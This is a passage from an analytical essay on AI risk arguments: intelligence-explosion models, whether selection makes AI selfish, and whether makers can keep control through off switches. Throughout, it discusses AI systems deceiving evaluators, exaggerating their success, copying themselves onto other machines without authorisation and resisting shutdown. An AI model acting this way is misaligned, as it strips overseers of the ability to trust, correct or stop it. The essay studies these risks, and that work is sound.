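An observer would struggle to tell which column they were in. A small change in λ and β makes the difference between a singularity and a century of slowing progress, yet after five doublings the columns differ by less than three years. Ord stresses that measurements of AI capability are too rough to settle such a close question. Even a precise measurement would apply only to the period it covered, and *r* could change later.

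The equation also leaves out gains in intelligence, which the fourth premise requires. Since *A* stands for efficiency, the machines in the model become more numerous or faster, but not cleverer. Ord calls this a labour explosion. A million tireless engineers could outproduce the company that built them even if none of them had an idea that their makers couldn't have had. He thinks the model may give a lower bound, because the machines could also spend some of their effort on becoming more intelligent, but nobody has yet modelled this properly.

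### The time each round takes

An equation of this kind treats improvement as continuous, as if an AI became slightly better at research every instant and used the gain at once. In practice, researchers have to design a model, train it and put it to work before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the *generation time*, a term from the study of populations and epidemics.

He compares the process to the howl of a microphone placed too near its loudspeaker. The sound rises in steps, though it seems smooth, because each louder sound has to travel back to the microphone before the system can amplify it again. At 30 metres, each step lasts about a tenth of a second, while for AI a step could last months or years.

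This changes the conditions for a singularity. If every round takes at least a month, there can be only twelve rounds in a year. Each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite at the end of the year, even if every AI is a thousand times as capable as the one before. To get a vertical asymptote, infinitely many rounds have to fit into a finite time. Ord proves that this happens exactly when two conditions hold:

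- The generation times, added together, come to a finite total.
- The gains in capability, added together, grow without limit.

Neither condition can make up for the other. The generation time must shrink towards zero fast enough to keep the total time finite. If the generations take one year, then half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, the total grows without limit, and there is no singularity however large the gains are. If the first generation takes one year and each later one takes half as long as the last, the total is two years. Capability then goes to infinity at the end of the second year, even if each generation adds only the same small amount.

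Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described a process of this second kind in 1985. He imagined AIs taking over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes them two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, so their speed is infinite at the end of the fourth year.

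Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, because a chip factory needs at least that long to change its equipment. The first four doublings are unchanged and end after three years and nine months, with computers 16 times as fast. Every later doubling takes three months, so speed grows 16-fold each year and there is no singularity. At the end of the fourth year, the computers are 32 times as fast instead of infinitely fast. They are 512 times as fast after five years and 8,192 times as fast after six. At the original pace of one doubling every two years, they would be eight times as fast after six years.

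Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would work as a floor of this kind, at least for developers who obey the law. Ord's theorem implies that their models couldn't reach a singularity. But the Solomonoff example with a three-month floor is hardly reassuring, and a waiting period limits the number of rounds but not how much each one adds.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get close to zero. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but training a new model takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's chips could take decades. The quick improvements are likely to run out unless the slow ones make more of them possible. He therefore expects any explosion to go through several phases. Growth would first speed up as AI takes over from people and shortens each generation, then settle into a fast but steady exponential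 when generations can't get any shorter, and finally level off.

It is uncertain how intelligent self-improving machines would become before leveling off. Ord lists several limits that might stop them before they reach the limits of intelligence itself, including those of silicon chips, neural networks, and the available training data. For instance, much human knowledge has never been put into words, and a machine might have no way to learn it. Discussions of superintelligence often assume that machines would stop only at the limits of intelligence.

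Growth can also be much faster than exponential without producing a singularity. Suppose an AI's capability rose by 10 per cent in the first month, 20 per cent in the second, 30 per cent in the third and so on. It would remain finite in every later month, although the simple equation would suggest a singularity. But capability would be about 310 times its starting level after a year, so the absence of a singularity would make little practical difference to anyone living through that year.

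### How far the loop has got

The inputs to AI are easier to measure than self-improvement. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), estimates how fast "effective compute" is growing. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, and spending on hardware grows by a factor of about 2.5. Better algorithms also cut the computing power needed for a given result to about a third each year, which has the same effect as tripling the hardware. Together, these factors multiply effective compute by about 11 a year, which the report rounds down to 10.

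These rates come mostly from a decade in which people did nearly all the research, so they describe the pace before any intelligence explosion. If they lasted another ten years, effective compute would grow 10-billion-fold. But each factor is uncertain, and spending can't grow 2.5-fold a year indefinitely.

It is also unclear how much growth in effective compute would increase capability. Genewein and colleagues consider two possibilities. If each equal step in capability needs ten times as much effective compute as the last, tenfold growth a year produces only steady progress, much as Thorstad would expect. If capability rises in proportion to effective compute, it grows exponentially. They think either could be true, or anything in between. However, they cite the International AI Safety Report, which found that performance on many tests had accelerated in recent years.

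In some fields AI already does work that few people could match. The report's examples include a proof about the equations of fluid flow, hundreds of mathematical manuscripts produced in one batch, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. AI also translated a 500,000-line program into a different programming language in under two weeks. A computer can check at least part of the result in each of these tasks, such as whether the translated program runs, so they are consistent with machines overtaking people in some abilities first.

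AI also helps with AI research, but according to Genewein and colleagues, automation of this research "has only just begun", and nobody knows when frictions will set in and turn fast growth into an S-shaped curve. They recommend tracking the frictions and the degree of automation, which would take few resources and might greatly improve forecasts.

Loops that run without people have so far tended to stop improving early. Zhang and colleagues review several. In Self-Refine, a language model criticises and rewrites its own answer, and the gains level off after a few rounds. Models that get no outside feedback often fail to correct their reasoning and sometimes make it worse. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an AI system that rewrites its own code, still depends on tests and criteria that people designed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no system in use has convincingly improved its own ability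 to improve.

This is good evidence that a model can't get far by talking to itself, but weaker evidence about how far a company can improve its models. The studies of Self-Refine and of uncorrected reasoning date from 2023 and 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. Most of these loops also change only the model's instructions or the software around it, and Ord would expect the gains from such loops to end quickly. AI companies use their models to help train new ones, with people and outside tests supplying the feedback that an isolated model lacks. That process is slower, and a plateau in Self-Refine doesn't show that progress from it will level off too.

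The best-known measure of AI's general progress, the "time horizon", is unreliable for the most capable models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, records how long skilled people take to complete various computer tasks, then finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. Time horizons have grown exponentially in recent years, perhaps faster than exponentially. But the longest tasks in the current set take people about 16 hours, and METR warns against using the set to estimate longer horizons. A model with a one-month horizon might be hard to distinguish from one with a horizon of a few days.

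Longer tasks would help only up to a point, because even an infinite time horizon would not show that a machine had surpassed its makers in general. Ord compares a time horizon to the average time a machine runs before it breaks down. A machine that never broke down would have an infinite score, but that would mean only that it was 100 per cent reliable. Similarly, a model with an infinite time horizon would succeed at every task of the kind METR sets, however long. It might still learn slowly from experience or lack originality, and another model might manage much harder problems.

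A time horizon also doesn't measure how long each round of improvement takes, and Ord's theorem depends on that. He suggests that governments could require the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. If those times kept falling from one model to the next, that would be a warning that capability tests could not provide.

### Why speed matters

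In Bostrom's fastest scenario, machines go from roughly human ability to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. Whoever starts in the lead gets too far ahead for anyone to catch up, and a single machine might end up running the world. Thorstad points out that this conclusion depends on the speed. If the rise takes decades, competitors have time to build their own machines, and people have time to study the early ones and respond to problems.

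Suppose a government needs two years to notice a problem with AI and pass a law about it. If capability doubles every two years, the machines are twice as capable when the law takes effect as they were when the problem appeared. If capability grows sixteenfold each year, as in the Solomonoff example with a floor, they are 256 times as capable, and the law may cover machines that nobody uses any more. Laws can fall behind in this way even without a singularity, as long as machines change much faster than institutions do.

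Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe the problem as a gap between what AI can do and people's ability to understand, monitor and interrupt it. The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control. They add that this need not be disastrous, because existing safeguards may have enough margin. A fast rise in capability uses up that margin sooner and leaves less time to find out how large it was. A separate danger is that a fast rise can shift the balance of power so suddenly that one side has a reason to attack.

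If machines overtake their makers gradually, the makers can test their methods of control on machines that are still weaker than they are in most respects. A failure then might be expensive or even deadly, but people could usually still switch the machine off and try something else. If the change is sudden, the first serious test may involve a machine that can stop them from doing so.

Still, extra time helps only if people use it. Sienicki and Sienicki also consider a slow route to the same loss of control, in which people hand over one decision after another until they cannot realistically take them back. No emergency would occur along the way to make anyone stop.

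## Does letting machines evolve make them selfish?

A rise in capability, fast or slow, doesn't explain why machines would want things their makers don't. The only explanation in the Catalyst's speech is the word "evolve". If evolution tends to make machines selfish, the speech does contain the missing ninth premise, because the machines' aims would diverge from their makers' without anyone intending it.

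Biology makes it plausible that machines left to evolve would become selfish. Cuckoos came to lay their eggs in other birds' nests without anyone designing them to, because the cuckoos that did so left more young. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that natural selection is a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, and that it works in software as well as in living things. He finds it strange that people who fear AI usually ignore natural selection and rely on instrumental convergence, which in his view rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and wanting are connected.

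### Redesign and natural selection

A population changes when some members leave more copies than others, which is selection, or when the new copies differ from the old ones. An equation that George Price published in 1972 adds the two effects together. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, starts from this equation, which in simplified notation is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

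Here *z* is any trait, and Δz̄ is the change in its average from one generation to the next. The number *w* is how many copies a member leaves relative to the average member. The covariance Cov(w, z) measures selection and is positive if members with more of the trait leave more copies. The remaining term is the average of Δz, the difference in the trait between a member's copies and the member itself, weighted by the number of copies. In animals this difference comes mostly from random mutation, while in AI it includes deliberate redesign.

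Suppose half of a company's AI assistants flatter the user in 10 per cent of their answers and the other half in 30 per cent, so the average is 20 per cent. If customers order twice as many copies of the more flattering kind, the average rises to about 23.3 per cent. If engineers also adjust every new copy to flatter 5 percentage points less often, the average falls to about 18.3 per cent, so the redesign more than offsets the effect of customers' selection.

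The Catalyst's argument relies on redesign to explain how machines surpass their makers. If "evolve" is also meant to explain rivalry, selection has to favour rivalry strongly enough to spread it faster than any engineers can remove it. Engineers could also make a machine hostile by mistake, but that would be an ordinary alignment failure, which doesn't require evolution.

### Do AI systems meet the conditions?

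The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection in 1970. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, a paper in the journal Philosophical Studies, use them to examine AI:

- *Variation*: the members of a population differ.
- *Differences in reproduction*: some kinds of member survive and reproduce more than others.
- *Heredity*: offspring resemble their parents in the traits that affect this success.

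A company may run a million copies of one model, but selection can't favor one identical copy over another. It acts on differences between versions of a model, between rival companies' models, and between the agents users build by giving the same model different instructions and tools.

These variants differ in how far they spread. Developers run more copies of a model that sells well and withdraw one that doesn't. They also select during development by keeping the changes that improve test results.

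Heredity is more complicated. A copied model is identical to the original, and a new model usually inherits code, methods and data from older ones. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that models already help to select or create their successors' training data, which would give them another way to pass on traits. But developers also borrow from competitors, so traits can spread between separate lines of models. Developers also sometimes replace a whole design at once, whereas selection builds up complicated traits most easily through many small inherited changes.

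*A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that selection can change a population whose members never copy themselves. If so, selection might act on AI models when some stay in service and others are switched off.

AI therefore meets Lewontin's conditions, at least loosely, and Boudry and Friederich don't deny it. But dogs meet them too, so meeting the conditions doesn't show whether what evolves will be selfish.

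### The case for selfish machines

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in his 2023 paper "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" that machines left to evolve will probably be selfish. He calls an AI selfish if its behavior spreads its own kind at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to do so.

Hendrycks expects competition to select which AIs survive. A company whose AI waits for approval loses business to a rival whose AI acts at once, so companies and governments hand over more decisions to AI. An AI told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, and will tend to earn less. An AI that runs the payroll and the power supply is difficult to switch off, so it survives when its owners discard others. If he is right, competition can favour AI that deceives people, gains influence and preserves itself, even if no buyer asks for these traits.

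Hendrycks doubts that the reasons animals cooperate would protect people from machines. An animal may help another that can help it in return, but people would have little to offer machines that far surpassed them. Animals also help their relatives, and machines would be more closely related to one another than to us. A generation of machines might last minutes, so whatever traits selection favours could spread before people noticed them.

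He also sees the trend in the history of AI. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that engineers could read. Developers have since moved to systems that learn for themselves, which perform better but which nobody fully understands. This shows that competition can lead developers to give up a safety feature. It is much weaker evidence of selection for selfishness, because a system can be hard to understand and still do what it is told.

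### Makers as breeders

Boudry and Friederich reply that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He shows that AI meets Lewontin's conditions, which cover any selection, including selection by a breeder. He then draws conclusions that hold only for selection that nobody directs. Wolves compete for food and mates without supervision, while dog breeders have long killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. Both evolve, but many dog breeds have become meek and obedient.

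Boudry and Friederich argue that whether a population is domesticated depends on who controls its reproduction. People decided to build and release GPT-5. GPT-4 did not produce it by making slightly different copies of itself and competing with other models in the wild. As long as people make those decisions, Boudry and Friederich expect any sign of a hunger for power to count against a model, because its makers will try to weed it out.

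They add that domesticated animals and machines can still be dangerous. Breeders have produced vicious fighting dogs, and an army could select machines for killing people efficiently. But such machines would be dangerous because their makers wanted them to be, which doesn't support the argument that machines must come to oppose their makers.

Hendrycks could answer that under fierce competition the market decides what gets built, whatever developers would prefer. Boudry and Friederich point to air travel, where safety has kept improving alongside competition. Passengers care about safety, regulators enforce it, and an airline can go bankrupt after a disaster, as Pan Am did after the Lockerbie bombing revealed failures in its security. But the comparison is too favorable to AI, because a plane crash is public and no customer wants one, while users may not notice a fault in an AI system, or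 may even like it.

Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, two biologists and an AI researcher, objected to the comparison with animals in April 2026. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they warned that AI capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. Farmers selected for things like the taste of milk, which has no effect on how easy a cow is to control. Makers select AI for intelligence, and people can control animals largely because people are more intelligent.

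In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers this with the example of chess programs. Decades of selection have made them far better than any grandmaster and no harder to control. That is a good reply to the claim that intelligence automatically brings a desire to dominate. But a chess program can only choose moves, so it has no opportunity to deceive its makers or copy itself. Selection for skill at running a company would act on a much wider range of behaviour.

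### A five per cent advantage

Even a small advantage matters if it lasts. Suppose 1 per cent of the AI agents in use belong to a variant that exaggerates its own success, and this leads customers to order 5 per cent more copies of it in every round than they otherwise would. Its share is about 1.05 per cent after one round but about 57 per cent after 100 rounds, even though nobody chose to fill the market with agents that exaggerate.

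If makers also remove a tenth of the variant's copies in each round, each copy leaves only 0.945 copies on average (1.05 × 0.9), and the variant dwindles. Removing just under 5 per cent in each round is enough to stop it from growing in number, so makers don't need to find every copy, but the removal has to be accurate, as the table shows.

| What makers remove in each round | Growth compared with ordinary agents | The variant's share after 100 rounds |
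|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.05 | 57% |
| 10% of the variant | 0.945 | 0.0035% |
| 4% of the variant | 1.008 | 2.2% |
| 10% of the variant and, by mistake, 6% of ordinary agents | 1.005 | 1.7% |

In the last row, makers are as strict with the variant as in the second, but it spreads anyway because they also remove so many of its honest competitors. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) finds a similar threshold in a more elaborate model, in which people can restore AI systems after failures or give extra resources to the ones whose behaviour they like. If people target this help too inaccurately, selection favours AI systems with no alignment at all, even when the systems can't recover without it. The model can also produce a mixture of aligned and self-directed behaviour that grows faster in the long run than either would alone.

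Removal also makes the remaining boasting harder to detect. Suppose that one in a thousand of the boastful agents exaggerates too subtly for its makers to catch. These agents keep the full 5 per cent advantage, while the makers remove a tenth of the others each round. After 100 rounds, the undetectable agents make up about 97 per cent of the remaining boastful agents but only roughly 0.13 per cent of all agents, so the makers would think they had nearly solved the problem. If nothing else changed, the undetectable agents would make up half of the population after about 236 rounds.

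What selection favours therefore depends on who selects and on what they can see. Makers who dislike a trait can breed it out if they can recognise it, but they may remove only the forms they recognise.

### Selecting for what makers can see

Harris's model shows how deception could spread among AI systems that design their own successors. In it, people can't control which successors a program proposes, but they decide how much computing power its descendants get, and that amount is the program's fitness.

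A program's fitness today is a poor guide to whether its line will last. Harris measures long-run success by the *lineage exponent*, which multiplies growth across generations instead of adding it. Suppose one line grows by 20 per cent in every generation, while another alternately doubles and halves. The second has the higher ordinary average, 1.25 against 1.2, but after ten generations the first is about six times its original size and the second is no larger than when it started. Someone who always chooses the program that performs best today might therefore choose one whose descendants do poorly.

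Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model, since a program may design worse successors. Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest reachable level if it has an upper limit and every program has at least some minimum chance of producing a line of descendants just like itself.

High fitness is good for people only if fitness measures what they want. If programs can also raise their fitness by deceiving the people who judge them, selection produces both ability and deception. For example, a program that earns 75 points for its work and 10 more for making that work look better than it is will beat an honest program that earns 80.

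Harris suggests selecting by objective results, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of by human judgement. This would remove the reward for charming the judges. But many things people want from AI, such as wise advice, have no objective test. Even a good test can omit something important, and Harris finds that if there is no limit to how bad the harm can be, the outcome can be catastrophic even when fitness reaches its maximum.

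Boudry and Friederich consider an AI that hides its selfishness to pass a test. Such an AI must already be selfish, so the hiding can't explain where the selfishness came from, and they warn that the argument risks becoming circular. They don't rule out other disasters caused by deceptive AI. In Harris's model, deceptive programs get more computing power without having to intend anything, much as moths with misleading wing patterns get eaten less often.

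Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* contrasts AI with a moth. A moth's genes spread if its disguise works, but a chatbot's spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone once it is in use. This seems right for a single conversation with a finished model. But if developers train the next version on users' reactions, whatever behavior earned approval can spread.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, within days of its release because it was excessively flattering. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had helped weaken the signal that limited flattery. Through their ratings, users had selected for a trait that OpenAI didn't want, and OpenAI was able to select against it because it was so obvious. A slight tendency to agree with users would be much harder to notice and would still win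 approval.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that people select AI for being useful, so AI becomes submissive and tries to please its users rather than control them. It treats flattery as a sign that machines are becoming the opposite of selfish. The danger is that AI will confirm people's unrealistic beliefs and make them more extreme. This account fits the GPT-4o case well, but traits other than submissiveness also please people. An agent that hides its mistakes may please its user, who may then trust it with more decisions.

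Evidence that AI is becoming better behaved is hard to interpret for the same reason. Boudry cites a claim that newer models do better on alignment tests, which he attributes to domestication. He may well be right, but models that had only become better at passing the tests would get the same scores.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add in *Reply to Boudry* that makers of complex AI can judge only its outward behaviour, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to find. If a model does something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 1 per cent chance of revealing it. If customers then give the model a million tasks a day, it will cause about ten disasters daily on average.

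Boudry answers that breeders always worked like this, choosing dogs by their behaviour without knowing anything about genes. They did, and the method produced good dogs. But a breeder could tolerate an occasional bite, whereas a similar lapse by a machine running a power station could do much more harm.

### Selection that nobody directs

All sides agree that undirected selection among AI systems would be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich say AI would then have "gone feral", like domestic animals that escape and breed without human control. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call this situation an "ecosystem" and contrast it with selection by a "breeder".

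Software can evolve in this way. In Tierra, a simulated world, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time with no human selecting among them. Parasitic programs emerged, followed by others that lived off the parasites. Researchers keep such experiments isolated from other computers, and the programs are far simpler than a language model.

Current AI development is closer to breeding than to natural selection. Boudry's example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, where versions get descendants based on how they perform on tests that people designed. Müller and his co-authors worry more about models that anyone can download and modify. A company might select for obedience, but the people who modify its model might select for holding users' attention or evading filters. Boudry replies that these people are still breeders, and that many breeders with different tastes produce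 many kinds of dog rather than one dangerous kind. But if nearly all of them select for holding users' attention, differences in their other tastes won't prevent that trait from spreading.

The technical barriers to AI systems reproducing outside human control are falling. Müller and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting, and a 2026 study in which language models exploited security flaws to copy themselves onto other machines without authorisation. They concede that evolution didn't cause this behaviour. Natural selection would also require the copies to vary, pass on their differences and survive people's attempts to delete them.

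Those attempts could make matters worse. Müller and his co-authors compare them to antibiotics, which kill most bacteria but leave the resistant ones to multiply. Boudry accepts this, and thinks some AI will probably go feral eventually, through accident or malice. He expects an arms race like the one with computer viruses, in which obedient AI helps to hunt the feral kind and neither side wins permanently. He notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He mentions an exception, the large animals that prehistoric humans hunted to extinction, but argues that feral AI would face capable opponents. His forecast therefore depends on obedient AI keeping up with the feral kind.

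Boudry nevertheless supports a ban on releasing AI that replicates itself. The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution* summarises the broader proposals of Müller and his co-authors, which include controls on replication and changes in selection pressure so that deception no longer gives an advantage. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators first to have a way to measure when a system can evolve enough to need such controls.

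Recursive self-improvement is one reason to think undirected selection is less likely. Boudry and Friederich ask why a machine far more intelligent than people would improve itself by blind trial and error when it could plan each change.

But planning within each machine doesn't prevent selection between machines. Companies plan their products, yet competition still determines which companies survive. If many self-improving machines competed for electricity and chips with no one in charge, the ones that took more could build more successors. This would produce the rivalry the Catalyst predicts, but the cause would be unregulated competition among many machines, which self-improvement alone doesn't create.

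### Spreading by being useful

Selection could also make machines powerful without making them fight. Butler made this point in *Erewhon*, in the treatise against machinery, where he wrote that machines "serve that they may rule". People have reason to build more of the machines that serve them well, and to arrange their lives around them. In time people can't manage without these machines, even though none has ever disobeyed.

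The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg go further. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, they argue that humans and AI could one day function as a single evolutionary individual, as two microbes did when they merged into the ancestor of all complex cells. The idea is speculative, and the precedent is not entirely comforting, because one of those microbes became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy but has lost most of its genes and can no longer live on its own.

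Growing dependence would also weaken the makers' position as breeders. Breeding works because the breeder can refuse to let an animal reproduce. If withdrawing a model would close the hospitals, its makers might still have the legal right to withdraw it, but the harm would make that right very hard to use.

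## Can makers keep control of machines more capable than themselves?

A breeder controls a dog by deciding whether it may breed, even though the dog runs faster. Makers could lose this kind of control over machines that surpass them if the machines' aims diverge from their own and the makers cannot correct them, but the Catalyst's speech leaves out both premises.

Either premise can hold without the other. Nobody can correct Asimov's Machines, but their goals match people's. A delivery drone that has learned to drop parcels over the wrong fence has the wrong goal, but an engineer can retrain it in an afternoon.

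Much of the disagreement among experts who expect superintelligence soon is about control. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, describe two camps with similar views of how fast and how far AI will advance. One assumes that the builders of superintelligence will be able to control it, and predicts that whoever builds it first will dominate the rest of the world. The other predicts that humanity will lose control of it, and then die out or permanently lose its influence.

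### When the less capable are in charge

Less capable people direct more capable ones every day. A patient decides whether to have an operation even though the surgeon knows more about it, and the surgeon's skill doesn't stop her from wanting the patient to recover. A board can dismiss a chief executive who understands the business better than any director, and his skill doesn't let him ignore the dismissal. Greater capability alone therefore doesn't imply that machines would oppose their makers or escape their control.

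*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) compares the relationship between a person and a robot to that between a company and an employee. A robot has the advantage that it has no built-in conflict with its makers, whereas an employee has interests of his own. A robot's aims go wrong because nobody can specify in advance a reward that encourages the right behaviour in every situation, much as no employment contract covers everything that might happen. Makers can also do things a company's board cannot, such as test a machine in a thousand simulated crises before deploying it and restore an earlier version if they don't like the current one.

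In other respects the comparison is too optimistic. A surgeon who ignored her patients' wishes could lose her income, her licence and her freedom, but these penalties might not deter a machine. A patient who doubts her can also ask another surgeon. Makers can ask another machine, but it may repeat the first one's mistake if both learned from the same data.

People in charge also need to understand enough to disagree. Conitzer asks whether a judge deciding on bail will ever overrule an opaque AI system that labels the defendant high-risk. A judge who never did would keep the legal power to decide but would no longer really be using it. If experienced judges tend to defer to simple systems in a familiar setting, he says, people will find it hard to resist a superhuman AI's arguments about an even more capable AI.

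A surgeon can explain an operation well enough for the patient to choose, but a much larger gap in capability might make this impossible. Conitzer compares it to asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can show whether it wants dinner or a walk first, but that doesn't help choose a country.

Makers can also lose control of machines that have not surpassed them. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that fairly limited systems can be hard to control if people use them widely enough or connect them to important decisions.

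### Where would different aims come from?

According to the orthogonality thesis, a capable machine could have almost any aim. Instrumental convergence is the idea that machines with many different aims would have a reason to resist correction. We can't predict from either idea which aims training will produce.

Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is pessimistic about keeping control. As the philosopher Joe Carlsmith summarizes it in his critique, the book argues that training keeps whatever drives happen to earn the reward, and these may be nothing like human ones. A machine that behaves well in training may behave catastrophically once it becomes more powerful or meets an unfamiliar situation.

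Carlsmith, who wrote the critique shortly before joining Anthropic, finds this worry serious but overstated. Language models begin by learning from human writing, so they need some grasp of helpfulness and honesty early on. Our ancestors, by contrast, couldn't evolve a desire to spread their genes as such, because they had no concept of genes. A model can understand honesty without caring about it, but Carlsmith thinks a concept learned this early is more likely to shape what the model ends up wanting.

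He also complains that pessimists count the evidence unfairly. If a chatbot's strange behaviour is evidence that alignment is hard, good behaviour in unfamiliar situations, which is much more common, should be evidence that alignment is easier than they think.

Still, Carlsmith thinks it quite plausible that today's models would have strange motives if we could see them properly. His main reply is that makers can tolerate some strangeness. They would need to get a machine's long-term aims exactly right only if they meant to let it reshape the world without further correction. If the machine is meant to follow instructions, it mainly has to reject certain actions, such as deceiving its makers or resisting shutdown, and its reasons don't have to be human ones. Programs that recognise cats in photographs make some mistakes no person would, but they can still be reliable enough to use.

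Carlsmith concedes that the comparison leaves out one danger. A machine with a long-term aim may go through possible actions until it finds one that its scruples don't quite cover, whereas a photograph doesn't search for the program's blind spots. Carlsmith also says it seems extremely dangerous to rely on alien motives to keep machines from seeking power over people less intelligent than they are, though he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that this might work.

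### The off-switch game

If makers get a machine's aims slightly wrong, they can still correct it as long as it lets them switch it off. Omohundro's reasoning suggests that it won't, since a machine that is off can't achieve its goal. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors use a simple game to show when a machine will let itself be switched off.

A robot wants to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what she wants. It has a plan, and it can do one of three things:

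- carry out the plan at once, bypassing its off switch;
- switch itself off;
- tell her the plan and wait, so that she can either let it go ahead or switch it off.

The robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here *U* is the plan's value to the human, π(*U*) is the chance that she allows a plan of that value, and E is the average over everything the robot thinks possible. The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of acting at once or switching off, whichever is better.

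If the human never makes a mistake, she stops the plan exactly when it would be bad for her. The robot's goal is to do what is good for her, so it loses nothing by waiting for her decision and may avoid an error. A switch that lightning might trip has no such benefit, because lightning is no more likely to stop a bad plan than a good one.

Suppose a good plan is worth 10 to her and a bad one −10. The table compares acting at once with waiting, first for a human who never errs and then for one who errs one time in ten.

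| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Act at once | Wait, human never errs | Wait, human errs one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

If the human never errs, the advantage of waiting shrinks from 4 to 0.1 as the robot becomes 99 per cent confident, and to zero when it is certain, but waiting is never worse. If the human sometimes errs, waiting is worse once the robot's confidence exceeds 90 per cent. In this version of the game, the robot accepts the off switch as long as its confidence in its plan is lower than the human's reliability.

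Superiority starts to matter here because a more capable machine will often have better grounds for confidence, and people will look less reliable to it by comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. The car shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. As machines improve, adults' judgment might come to seem as unreliable to them as the toddler's.

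The risk of greater harm can restore the incentive to wait. If a bad plan did more than 110 units of harm instead of 10, even a robot that was 99 per cent confident in its plan should wait for the human who errs one time in ten. A machine that took rare disasters seriously would therefore accept correction for much longer than one that planned only for the likely result.

### Doubts about the off switch

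The robot in the game can learn what the human wants only by seeing whether she presses the switch, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit is an important limitation. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, use those sources to study her preferences, and then decide for itself.

Whether a machine defers to a human also depends on what each can observe. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a machine that knows everything the human knows has no reason to defer to her, and in some cases the machine defers less even though the human is better informed. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that a machine might not value learning, and that one that does might still fail to learn people's actual preferences.

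Makers can't escape these difficulties by making a machine very unsure of itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reports that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot which is too uncertain will readily ask for permission but will be too inefficient to be useful. They also found that this inefficiency grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from, so too much uncertainty would make a general-purpose machine especially inefficient.

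The machine may also be uncertain about the wrong things. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines machines of this kind with an error in their code. In one example, an action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and only she knows which. One machine in ten has a plus sign where there should be a minus, so it scores the disastrous case as +54 and ignores her instruction to shut down. A faulty machine and the disastrous case occur together 5 per cent of the time, which loses her 2.5 on average. The most she could gain is 2, so she would do better without the machine.

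A shutdown command that the machine can't overrule solves the problem in Carey's example, unless the machine can avoid the situations in which the command works. Rewarding the machine generously for shutting down doesn't help, because it then shuts down even when it is working properly. Makers could try to make it indifferent between shutting down and carrying on, but it would then dismantle the button for parts if it gained even slightly from doing so. *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves three theorems which suggest that the difficulty is widespread. They show that agents that satisfy some innocent-looking conditions will often try to stop the button being pressed, or to get it pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so.

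All this concerns machines that calculate what is best for people and then act on the result. Developers instead train language models to behave well, which may offer a more direct solution. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a proposal by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that training which rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown could make a machine's acceptance of correction stable. The proposal is plausible, but it depends on the training carrying over to situations it didn't include. Whether training carries over in this way is also the main uncertainty about the machine's other aims.

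### A hundred generations

Makers of self-improving machines have to preserve their aims in every new generation. If each new machine has a 99 per cent chance of keeping those aims, only about 37 per cent of lineages would still have them after 100 generations (0.99^100). If checks catch nine in ten failures before the machine builds a successor, the chance of losing the aims falls to 0.1 per cent per generation, and about 90 per cent of lineages would still have them after 100 generations (0.999^100).

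Both results depend on several assumptions: that the risk is the same in every generation, that one generation's success or failure doesn't affect the next, that a lineage that loses its makers' aims never recovers them, and that makers repair every failure they catch without creating a new one. Changing these assumptions can change the results completely.

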